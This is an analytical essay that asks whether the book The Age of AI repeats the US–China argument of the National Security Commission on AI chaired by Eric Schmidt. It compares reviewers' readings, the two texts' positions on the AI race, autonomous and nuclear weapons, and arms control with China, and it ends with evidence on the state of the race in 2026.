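# Does The Age of AI repeat the US–China argument of Eric Schmidt's AI commission?

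## The book, the commission and what reviewers said

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* is a book about artificial intelligence by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. Hachette Book Group released it on 2 November 2021. Eight months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body that Schmidt chaired, had sent the President and Congress its final report on how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. A few reviewers compared the two and concluded that the book continues the commission's work.

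Kissinger had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was executive chairman of the company and its successor, Alphabet, until 2017. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, was the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, published in The Nation, the journalist Doug Henwood traces the book to a talk Kissinger happened to hear at a conference, about a computer playing the board game Go. Kissinger described the worries it gave him in a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, "How the Enlightenment Ends", which led to the book.

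Most of the book concerns knowledge and human identity. Modern AI learns from examples instead of following rules written by people, and the authors expect it to reach more and more of its results in ways that nobody can follow. They ask what becomes of human reason, which Western thinkers since the Enlightenment have treated as the main way of knowing the world. The political scientist Joseph Nye retells their main examples in his review, *Our AI Odyssey* (2021). AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, played chess against itself for four hours and then beat the strongest existing chess program 28 times, with 72 draws and no losses. MIT researchers found the antibiotic halicin in 2020 by using AI to model millions of compounds. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, wrote a plausible false news story about Nye in under a minute.

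The Age of AI discusses geopolitics mostly in two of its seven chapters, and people who say the book is about China are referring to these two. Chapter 5 covers security and world order. Chapter 4 covers network platforms, the book's term for digital services that gain value as more people use them, such as search engines and social networks.

### The commission and its report

Congress created the NSCAI in 2018, in Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for the following fiscal year. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the commissioners were to recommend how to advance AI so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The act listed the matters they had to examine, starting with national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, and including research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use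 and ethics. Commissioners who wrote about AI as a contest between nations were therefore answering the question Congress had given them, while Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were free to choose their own for the book.

According to NSCAI's list, members of Congress from both parties, or their committees, chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt. Four commissioners were serving executives or senior scientists at large technology companies. VentureBeat names them as Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to become Amazon's chief executive; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud. Others came from NASA's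 Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Georgetown University and Dakota State University.

NSCAI's *The Final Report* runs to 756 pages. Its sixteen main chapters fall into two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The first covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, autonomous weapons and civil liberties. The second covers talent, research money, patents, microchips and alliances. Detailed "blueprints", some with draft legislation, follow the chapters. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work write that the United States must win the AI competition with China. They call the $40 billion the commission wants for federal AI research a "modest down payment".

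The commissioners approved the report at a public session on 1 March 2021. The commission's press release, which Datanami carried as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), describes the vote as unanimous. VentureBeat reports that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 is about building the foundations for AI across the Department of Defense, and chapter 11 recommends new public investment in research and a national research infrastructure, so both concern markets in which Google and Microsoft sell. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies sell in some of the same markets.

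Schmidt chaired the commission and signed the letter, but fifteen people agreed on the report's text. It is fair to attribute its views to Schmidt, but the record does not support attributing them to him alone or treating every recommendation as his personal project.

### The charge

The fullest version of the criticism comes from Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University. In the November/December 2021 issue of The American Prospect, they describe the book as "a companion to the work that the NSCAI has already done" under Schmidt. The phrase comes from a discussion of publicity, in which they write that a new book gives Schmidt and his two co-authors the occasion for a well-funded campaign, with large audiences and probably some briefings of policymakers.

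They also say that the report and the book serve Big Tech's agenda through three rhetorical strategies: presenting the companies' AI and computing power as critical national infrastructure; proposing remedies that enrich the companies and fund AI research at leading universities, which ties academics to the industry and discourages dissent; and arguing that the companies matter too much to the national interest to be regulated or broken up. They consider the argument against regulation the most important, but attribute it only to the book, although they introduced all three strategies as common to both texts.

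Whittaker and Suchman mostly quote the book on the inevitability of AI. It says AI cannot be "uninvented", and that those who try to halt it will "merely cede the future" to people with more courage. They also count the book's examples and find that most of the AI systems it presents come from Google or companies Google bought, while Facebook and Microsoft appear with their failures. They attribute the Cold War rhetoric, and the warning that China could eclipse the United States, to the commission's report. None of the lines they quote from the book mentions China. The line about ceding the future implies a race, since it assumes others will build AI if we don't, but it names no rival. Their only remark on the book's own treatment of China is a passing reference to the "mythical specter of Chinese dominance", so their review doesn't show whether the book repeats the report's case on China.

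For their case about motive, Whittaker and Suchman rely on what Schmidt did next. In early October 2021, a month before the book came out, he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which took over many of the commission's people. Whittaker and Suchman call it a "shadow lobbying organization" for the technology industry. Schmidt has said that its model was the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, a privately funded programme that Kissinger led in the 1950s and used to press for much higher military spending. Whittaker and Suchman write that Schmidt and associates "could be read as trying for a repeat", in which the book supplies the picture of AI and China takes the place of the Soviet Union. Their caution is warranted. The dates make it plausible that Schmidt saw the book and SCSP as helping each other, but they do little to explain why three men wrote a book that, on Henwood's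 account, began with Kissinger's alarm about Go.

The other reviewer to make the connection wrote a slideshow for a technology news site, Gizmodo's *Here's What Henry Kissinger Thinks About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, probably in January 2022. The opening runs through Kissinger's career and then Schmidt's, including the commission and its advice to resist a ban on AI weapons and bring the military closer to private industry. "With all this in mind", it goes on, it only makes sense that the book "goes hard" on American exceptionalism. (The writer makes Schmidt co-head of the commission, which had one chair.)

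In the Gizmodo slide *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War*, the writer attributes the book's picture of a US–China struggle to Kissinger, "assuming it's his voice", and explains it by the last Cold War, without mentioning Schmidt. The slide quotes one passage on autonomous weapons and notes that the US government took the same position. It is one of six slides. Another reports that the authors want the major powers to compete within "verifiable limits", and two more are about human identity and reason. Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine, likewise calls national and international security the area that "Kissinger knows best". Neither reviewer had evidence of who drafted what, but the guess that this material came from Kissinger is reasonable, and it weakens the inference that the book's geopolitics came from Schmidt's work as chairman of the commission.

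### How other reviewers read it

Most reviewers did not make the link, including several who disliked the book and would have had a use for it.

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on AI policy, reviewed the book in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* for Issues in Science and Technology. He mentions Schmidt's chairmanship of the commission only to explain why it is unsurprising that Schmidt writes about AI. He objects to the book's technological determinism, arguing that it treats AI's advance and its opacity as settled and so overlooks the choices governments are making about transparency, bias and accountability. Rotenberg contrasts the book with Kissinger's position in 2018, when most foreign policy experts interested in AI were focused on China's rise but Kissinger worried about machines making decisions that people could neither understand nor control. Rotenberg complains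 that this worry has vanished from the book, but he does not say that rivalry with China has replaced it.

Henwood, who watched Kissinger and Schmidt discuss the book at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, thinks Rotenberg is slightly unfair, since some "Kissingerian gloom" survives, but agrees with Rotenberg about the inevitability. Henwood mainly criticises the hype, countering the authors' claims with a Tesla that nearly drove into a delivery truck and a newspaper article by GPT-3 that editors had pieced together from eight attempts. Much of that scepticism is now outdated after five years of progress. Henwood also raises Schmidt's financial interest, noting that he still owned about 1 percent of Google's stock. The review does not mention the commission.

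Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same chapters. His article, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, starts from hostility between Washington and Beijing. It describes the book as a warning that this hostility leads each side to build for the worst case, because neither can count the other's AI weapons as it once counted missiles. Gardels gives most space to the book's proposals for restraint and quotes its conclusion that states seeking national advantage need to be guided by "an ethic of human preservation". Readers could therefore find in the book either a case for American supremacy or a plea against pursuing advantage too far, which means that either some of them misread it or it contains both arguments.

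Reviewers in American military journals did not mention the NSCAI's work, though they had every reason to know it. In *The Age of AI*, a review for Joint Force Quarterly, Sutherlin (2023) finds the book's research thin and its policy statements banal, and recommends two other books on AI and military power instead. Major Donald Williams Jr. of the US Air Force, whose review in the Air University's Strategic Studies Quarterly is also titled *The Age of AI*, admires the book and takes its central question to be how AI will change human experience. Williams highlights the opacity of cyber weapons and the case for mutual restraint as points for strategists. The abstract of a US Army War College review, Glenn (2023), *Book Review*, lists international agreements on the use of AI among the book's primary themes and does not mention the commission.

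Among the reviewers who did not mention the connection between the book and Schmidt's commission, Nye's omission is the most telling. Nye's review has a section on the AI race, but it takes the case for China's strengths from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, not from the book. Nye then reports the book's closing proposal for a national commission of respected figures from government, business and academia, which would keep the country "intellectually and strategically competitive in AI" and raise awareness of what AI does to culture. Nye approves of the proposal but does not mention that Schmidt had just finished chairing a national commission on AI with members from all three sectors.

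The proposal counts partly against both sides of the argument. Half of its purpose, competitiveness, repeats what Congress had asked of the NSCAI. The other half suggests that the authors thought a commission on national security had not addressed the larger questions. In their essay *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, they ask for a body "staffed by many thinkers in many domains". Rotenberg points out that Kissinger had already asked for a national commission in 2018 and adds that the work "is still to be done", so Rotenberg, at least, did not think Schmidt's commission had done it.

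### Three claims in one criticism

To call the book a companion to the commission's work can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The similarity claim is that the book makes the same argument as the report. Readers can test it by comparing the two texts, and it could be true of China but false of arms control. Whittaker and Suchman make the claim about the standing of the technology companies, where they say the texts share strategies, and only faintly about China. Gizmodo implies it about weapons by setting the commission's advice next to the book's. Gardels does not discuss the report, but if Gardels's reading of the book is right, the two texts can be only partly similar on China.

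The influence claim is that the book got those arguments from the commission. Similarity alone cannot establish this, because Kissinger had been writing about the balance of power for more than sixty years and could have applied it to a new technology without the commission. Proof would require shared drafts or staff, or ideas that appear first in the commission's papers and are unlikely to have come from elsewhere. Gizmodo comes closest with "it only makes sense", which is an inference from two careers. Whittaker and Suchman do not claim that the book took ideas from the report.

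Only Whittaker and Suchman make the purpose claim in full, that the book was meant to advance the commission's programme or the industry's interests. Henwood only hints at the industry half, in a remark about Google stock. The purpose claim does not depend on the other two claims, because a book that hardly mentioned China could still help Google by persuading readers that AI is inevitable and that regulating it is dangerous. Much of what Whittaker and Suchman quote is evidence of that sort. But a text can serve an interest without having been written for that reason. They say both that the book serves Big Tech's agenda and that it is "working to bolster" it, and only the second wording needs proof of intent.

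## The race with China in the two texts

The book makes the same basic point as the final report, that AI is a contest, chiefly between the United States and China. Schmidt and Work write in the report's opening letter that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write in chapter 5 of the book that "A race for strategic AI advantage is already taking place", referring mainly to the same two countries.

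However, the first sentence is an instruction and the second is a description. In chapter 9 of the NSCAI report, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners turn their instruction into policy, telling the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Schmidt and Work even welcome the contest, because they expect competition to speed up innovation. They want the United States to race together with its partners toward goals such as vaccines, but to win the competition with China.

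The Age of AI uses that word more warily. The preface puts "win" in quotation marks. Chapter 4 says that strategists "should not assume that total victory is possible", and a passage that Gardels quotes adds that "prevailing requires a definition of success that can be sustained over time". Gardels takes this to mean that total victory is obsolete, which is a little stronger than the text, since a strategist can decline to assume victory without ruling it out. The advice also does not cancel the later passage in chapter 5, because chapter 4 is about rivalry between network platforms, while the race in chapter 5 is about military power.

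But The Age of AI also expresses doubts about military superiority, in another passage from Gardels's article: "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" NSCAI specified the lead it wanted, at least for hardware. The United States was to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microchips. Someone who had read only the book would believe in the race but be unsure how large a lead the country needs, or whether anyone could measure it.

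### Whether to stop

The two texts agree most closely on the danger of holding back. In chapter 5, The Age of AI considers what would happen if the United States and its allies were alarmed by AI's military uses and halted work on them. The result "would not be a more peaceful world". As Gizmodo quotes the rest, it would be "a less balanced world", in which states developed and used the most formidable weapons with "less regard for the concepts of democratic accountability". The argument is that other states, some of them less answerable to their citizens than democracies are, would carry on, so a halt by the democracies would give them an advantage without preventing the weapons. The sentence does not name China, but most readers will think of China first because the chapter is about a race with it.

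Critics have mostly quoted the line about ceding the future to people with more courage, which comes from chapter 1 and isn't specific to China. Rotenberg, in Issues in Science and Technology, jokes that most readers, given the choice, "will opt for Team Courage". The passage in chapter 5 is much better evidence for the claim that the book shares the commission's view of China, but neither Rotenberg nor Whittaker and Suchman quote it.

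The commissioners argue more against delay than against halting. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that its armed forces could lose their technical edge within a decade. They argued that human operators could not keep up with cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids at machine speed, so defending against them without AI was "an invitation to disaster". They wanted the Department of Defense ready to use AI widely by 2025. Their opposition to a global ban on autonomous weapons comes closest to the book's argument about halting.

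The commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, use an idea of Kissinger's to argue for urgency. Their letter opens with his "classic dilemma of statecraft", which is that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough they have often lost that freedom. Schmidt and Work conclude that America's "room for maneuver is shrinking". The commission took this idea from Kissinger months before the book came out. An urgent passage in the book, which Kissinger co-wrote, may therefore not come from the report at all.

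The two texts also give different reasons for continuing to compete. *The Age of AI* warns of a loss of balance, which the United States could avoid by keeping pace with its rivals, while the commissioners want to preserve a lead. In practice, a government that cannot measure its rival's AI may find it hard to tell whether it is level or ahead. It may therefore build as much under either aim, although only the first would give it a reason to stop at parity.

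Both cases for pressing on assume that rivals would advance much as before if America slowed down. More recent evidence makes that less certain. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that Chinese engineers have for a while stayed not far behind American laboratories by using distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he is right, an American halt would leave Chinese engineers with less to learn from, which would slow them but hardly stop them. The passage in chapter 5, however, is about military capabilities, which a rival cannot query over the internet as it can a commercial model.

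### Chinese companies and the Communist Party

Schmidt and Work write that "The AI competition is also a values competition". They call China's use of AI on its own population "a chilling precedent" and say that China is spreading its tools of surveillance and repression abroad. In chapter 9 of the NSCAI report, the commissioners apply the point to companies. They credit Chinese firms and researchers with advances in language processing and facial recognition, global 5G networks, and "a trove of respected AI papers". They write that "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective", except that a single-party authoritarian regime hostile to American interests leads the country.

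The Age of AI describes the ties between Chinese companies and the state more cautiously than the commission does. Chapter 4 says that companies' ties to the Communist Party "may be complex and varied". The two positions are compatible, because the commission's argument requires only that the party be able to give orders when it wants to, even if not every company takes orders from it. Ties that vary from firm to firm would not remove that worry.

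The two texts differ more clearly in the harm they describe. In *The Age of AI*, people on both sides would lose. Gardels quotes the authors' prediction that an industry founded on "community and communication" may end up uniting "blocs of users in separate realities", with less and less exchange between them. In the commission's report, the danger comes from one side, as an authoritarian government exports its way of using AI. Schmidt evidently saw no conflict, since his 2022 essay, *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, includes both the book's account of network platforms and the commission's warning about China.

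The commissioners rejected a full break with China, so their report is less hawkish than a sharp contrast between the two texts would suggest. NSCAI wrote that supply chains, research partnerships and business relationships link the two countries, and that cutting them could harm Americans. It proposed "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors and listed the trade-offs, such as keeping an advantage in hardware without suffocating American chip companies that depend on sales in their competitors' markets. Jodi Xu Klein's South China Morning Post article, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, opened with the commission's position that the US should compete head-on but not decouple completely.

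The disentanglement still involved substantial restrictions. Schmidt and his colleagues asked Congress for export controls, coordinated with allies, on the equipment that makes advanced chips. They also wanted broader disclosure by investors from competitor nations, and stricter visa vetting to limit research collaborations they thought risky.

### What Washington should do

The two texts differ most on what the government should do. The report sets out a programme of spending and reorganisation. Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to "expand and democratize" federal AI research, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They expected to need "hundreds of billions" in federal spending over the following years, and compared the effort to the $10 billion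 that Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money. In their testimony, Schmidt and colleagues stated the research request as annual funding, with the non-defence part doubling each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to run all this. The National Security Council dealt with security, the National Economic Council with the economy and the Office of Science and Technology Policy with research, but nobody below the President and Vice President had the job of reconciling them. The Vice President would chair the council, and a new assistant to the President would run it day to day and make sure technology got the President's attention. Its first task would be a national technology strategy. The commissioners denied that this amounted to "a state-directed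 economy" or a five-year plan, though they plainly wanted the government to steer more than it had.

The commissioners thought people were scarcer than money. Schmidt and Work call the shortage of skilled staff the "single greatest inhibitor" to getting AI into national security work. The remedies in the testimony by Schmidt and colleagues include an academy to train digital experts for government, a civilian reserve corps, and a corps of technologists already in government, modelled on the Army Medical Corps. The commissioners also asked for a second National Defense Education Act to fund thousands of fellowships, and for visa and green card reforms to attract skilled immigrants.

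The Age of AI contains no such programme in the geopolitical part of chapter 4, in chapter 5 or at the close of chapter 7. It asks there for a national body whose first job is to keep the country competitive in AI. The discussion of security adds the job of limiting escalation between rival powers, and the end of the book adds that of studying how AI affects culture.

Whittaker and Suchman charge in The American Prospect that both texts propose remedies that enrich technology companies and fund AI research at leading universities. The charge fits the commission's report well, because federal money for research and shared cloud computing would reach universities and the companies that sell to them, whatever else it achieved. It does not fit the chapters on national rivalry in The Age of AI. Those chapters leave out the commission's remedies, although one would expect to find them there if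 the book were meant to promote them.

The idea of a national body is also older than the commission's work. Kissinger began his 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* by warning that "human society is unprepared for the rise of artificial intelligence". Schmidt and Work's version, three years later, was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Kissinger ended by urging the government to consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision. Boing Boing (2018) quoted Kissinger's lines on 18 May, before the NSCAI had sat.

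National competition has a small place even there. "Other countries have made AI a major national project", Kissinger wrote, and the United States had not. He wanted the country to give AI a high priority, "above all" to relate the technology to humanistic traditions. In Issues in Science and Technology, Rotenberg contrasts a Kissinger worried about human reason with a foreign policy world fixed on China. The contrast is fair about Kissinger's main concern but leaves out this part of the ending.

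By 2021 competitiveness had moved from the background of the proposal to the first item on the body's list. The NSCAI did its work in the intervening years, and Schmidt may have brought the emphasis from there. But rivalry with China had become a common theme in Washington by then, and the rest of the proposal kept its older character. The government would run the body, as MIT News reports, but thinkers would still staff it, whereas the Technology Competitiveness Council would have consisted of cabinet secretaries and White House officials.

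### The balance in late 2026

It is partly a factual question how alarming China's progress was in 2021, and there are now more than five years of evidence. Schmidt and Work warned that China meant to overtake the United States in AI within ten years, and they considered that goal realistic. NSCAI gave China "a reasonable chance" of achieving it. Whittaker and Suchman, in The American Prospect, called Chinese dominance a "mythical specter".

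American models are months ahead of Chinese ones. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times article from September, reports that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Wang, in the Hoover Institution article, puts it at six to nine months. Kyle Chan put it at "several months or more" in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026. The gap may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

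China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with the best Chinese models only about 3 percent behind in performance, the narrowest margin on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but its figure need not contradict the others, because it measures the gap in performance rather than in time. When all the leading models do well on a test, a few points can take months to make up.

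The American lead in chips is much larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026 has half the computing throughput of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. Huawei will also make fewer chips, some 1.5 million against Nvidia's 6 million. Somala and Bye therefore estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and they expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. One cause is export controls, which keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

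Somala and Bye describe the H100 as two generations old, so on this comparison the United States has the two-generation lead that the commissioners asked for. But Nvidia still relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, a dependence that worried the commissioners.

The American lead in total computing power is smaller than the gap between the two companies' output in one year. Wang estimates that American capacity is roughly seven times China's and says that the gap is widening. It would be larger still if Chinese laboratories did not rent or smuggle chips they cannot buy. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, also for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs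 to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with sales figures. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

American companies are also spending more. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's great advantage is electricity. Wang's figures in the Hoover Institution article show that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang used to think this advantage made China more likely to win in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage. He has changed his mind over the past year and now expects Chinese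 chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

So China has not overtaken the United States, let alone come to dominate AI, and Whittaker and Suchman were right to distrust talk of dominance. But "mythical" is a poor word for a country whose best models trail America's by well under a year. The American lead also doesn't prove the commissioners wrong. The warning in Schmidt and colleagues' testimony applied only "if current trends do not change", and one change was that Washington restricted China's access to chips and the machines that make them, much as the commission had advised.

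## Autonomous weapons, arms control and talks with Beijing

The commission's final report and *The Age of AI* both combine warnings about China with proposals for restraint, which appear in chapter 4 of the report and chapter 5 of the book. The proposals overlap a good deal. But most of the commission's would not have required the United States to give anything up, while a few of the book's would limit what its armed forces could do.

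### Autonomous weapons

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* states that the commission "does not support a global prohibition" of autonomous weapons. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on how to define them, so a treaty might be too vague or might cover weapons the United States already had. Checking compliance would require foreign inspectors to read a weapon's code at short notice. The commissioners also expected promises from Russia and China to be empty, so the treaty would restrain only countries that obey international law. If allies joined while the United States stayed out, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

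The commissioners thought autonomous weapons could also spare civilians. They cited a study in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents where American forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Better target recognition might prevent some of these incidents.

The commissioners insist that "human judgment must be involved in decisions to take human life", but they do not want a person to approve every step. Once a commander has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may do the rest by itself. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need fresh authorisation more often than one underwater or in space. The commissioners consider the Pentagon's existing procedures adequate for this. They found little evidence that Russia or China had procedures as rigorous, but they based this partly on the fact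 that neither country had published its rules.

*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), an Arms Control Association article, contrasts this with the view of many human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that a fully autonomous weapon would comply with the laws of war. In the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots calls the report "shocking and frightening" and says it could spread weapons that decide whom to kill. The objection is also about incentives. Distrust of China and Russia may be justified, but if every power reasons from distrust, they will all build the weapons.

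*The Age of AI* is more restrictive than the commissioners. Chapter 5 says the United States distinguishes AI-enabled weapons, which people use to fight, from weapons that decide to kill on their own, and it calls this distinction "wise". It adds that the United States hopes no one will possess the second kind.

That is a poor description of American policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set the rules in force in 2021 and did not ban autonomous weapons. It let the armed forces use them, with a person supervising, to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against very fast or massed attacks, so long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. It also allowed some non-lethal uses, such as electronic attack on equipment. An autonomous weapon for any other use, including killing people, needed approval from two under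 secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive the requirements of that review, except the legal check.

The Pentagon therefore had a procedure for approving weapons that, according to the book, the United States hopes nobody will have. The Age of AI may be referring only to weapons that attack without any human authorisation. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but as the commission reads it, a person can meet that requirement without choosing each target. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes in an annotated copy that the Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision left the old ambiguities in place and made it easier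 to continue developing and buying autonomous weapons.

The commissioners had described the directive correctly, including its two rounds of approval, eight months before the book came out. Schmidt put his name to both accounts, but they differ, so the book's passage on autonomous weapons can't simply be a copy of the commission's chapter.

### Nuclear weapons

The commissioners wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called this one of the commission's most dramatic recommendations. The declaration would not have changed American practice, since only the president can order a nuclear strike. The commissioners hoped it would ease fears of a surprise attack and lead Russia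 and China to make the same promise.

The commissioners had doubts about both Russia and China. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate the launch of its missiles, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that Beijing would make the pledge. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such a pledge, but argued that it could still help, because a country has less reason to build a dangerous automatic system if it is fairly confident that its rivals are not building one.

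This reasoning fits poorly with their case against banning autonomous weapons, in which they dismiss Russian and Chinese promises as empty and treat the lack of verification as a reason not to sign. One can defend the difference, because a country that cheated on a ban might gain an advantage in battle, whereas secretly handing nuclear launch to a machine would bring it little benefit and considerable danger. But the pledge also required little sacrifice from Washington, which did not want to automate nuclear launch but did want autonomous weapons.

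Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher agree that humans must bear final responsibility, but they pay more attention to the conditions in which humans decide. In the passages that Gardels quotes, they ask nuclear states to review their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to include "cyberattacks on nuclear command and control or early warning assets" in the review. They also want rivals to agree on ways of "maximizing decision time during periods of heightened tension". A leader with only a few minutes to respond to a false warning could start a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the commission's pledge.

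To reduce this danger, the commissioners proposed "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a conflict from escalating automatically in certain situations unless a human stepped in. They also thought AI could help early-warning systems weed out false alarms. But the book's proposal would require more of the armed forces, because a military that expects to win by acting faster than its enemy gives up some of that advantage when it agrees to slow down. The authors accept that defences will have to be automated but still want humans to keep control of them, which will be hard during an attack at machine speed.

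### Talks with China

The United States already had a Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia, where officials from several departments discussed nuclear doctrine and how to avoid accidental escalation. For nearly a decade, China had resisted American attempts to set up an equivalent. The commissioners saw signs that Beijing had become more interested and wanted a dialogue that included military, diplomatic and security officials. American officials would use it to stress the dangers of fielding unsafe systems and to learn where each side thought a conventional war might escalate.

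The commissioners hoped that such talks would lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other. A version for autonomous systems would let each side know what to expect from the other's machines and make accidental clashes less likely. VentureBeat notes that the commission also wanted a broader high-level dialogue with China, in which the two countries could air grievances and look for ways to cooperate on problems such as climate change.

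Many of the ideas in chapter 4 came from arms control specialists. According to Klare, the Arms Control Association arranged an informal meeting in November 2020 between such specialists and the commission's representatives. The specialists asked for human control over nuclear decisions, for tripwires, and for talks with both Russia and China about the risks of automation. All three appeared in the final report in some form.

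The Age of AI recommends that leaders of rival nations speak regularly and compare their military doctrines, so that each understands the other's intentions and red lines. It then goes further than the commission, arguing in chapter 5 that the United States and China should agree not to "enter into a technologically advanced war with each other". Any large war between the two would be technologically advanced, so this comes close to a promise not to fight at all. The commission's incidents agreement is far more modest, but officials could draft it and navies could follow it.

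### Why AI is harder to count than warheads

During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's missile silos from space and compare the number with what a treaty allowed, because silos are large and don't move. Autonomy is mostly software, so two drones may look identical even though one needs an operator's approval for each target and the other doesn't, which is the difference a treaty would regulate. Their owner could also change the code after the inspectors had left. An inspector who read the code might learn how to defeat the weapon, which is why the commissioners thought that no government would agree to inspections.

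Software is also easy to copy, and much of it has civilian uses. Gardels points out that in cyberwar, an attacker can use ordinary networks and launch attacks from untraceable addresses.

Outsiders can estimate some inputs to AI, such as computing power, but only roughly. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for the Horinger data centre was almost four times the lower end. Even with an exact figure, outsiders could not tell whether a particular drone picks its own targets.

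Both texts say that verification was not yet technically feasible in 2021 and that governments should work on it. The commissioners suggest that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. A country could then show that a weapon had behaved as promised without handing over its code, but the records would not show what the weapon could do after a software update.

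To stop autonomous weapons from spreading, the commissioners wanted research into features that would prevent unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them. They would consider sharing these features with Russia and China, as the United States had shared electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. But they were unsure whether a comparable safeguard was possible for AI. They expected makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be especially hard to control.

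Here The Age of AI is more hawkish than the commission. It calls for the major AI powers to undertake a non-proliferation effort "backed by diplomacy and the threat of force" against states that seek the technology for "unacceptably destructive purposes". As one of the major AI powers, China would be a partner in this effort as well as a rival.

### Gizmodo's reading

Gizmodo's writer presents the line that the result of a halt "would not be a more peaceful world" as the authors' answer to human rights groups that oppose AI weapons. But the "capabilities" in that passage are nuclear, cyber and AI technologies together, and The Age of AI calls for arms control in the next paragraph.

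The passage is about a halt by the United States and its allies alone. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* explains that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several dozen countries want an international ban. Someone could think a one-sided halt dangerous and still support a treaty that binds every country.

The writer's reading has some basis in the text. The capabilities the authors mean include AI weapons, and their argument does count against giving them up unilaterally. But the writer then describes the authors and the US government as aligned because the government had rejected a binding UN agreement on such weapons a month earlier. The authors do approve of American policy, but they approve of it for the hope that nobody will have weapons that decide to kill. That hope puts them closer to the campaigners than to the commission,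 even if they are wrong about the policy.

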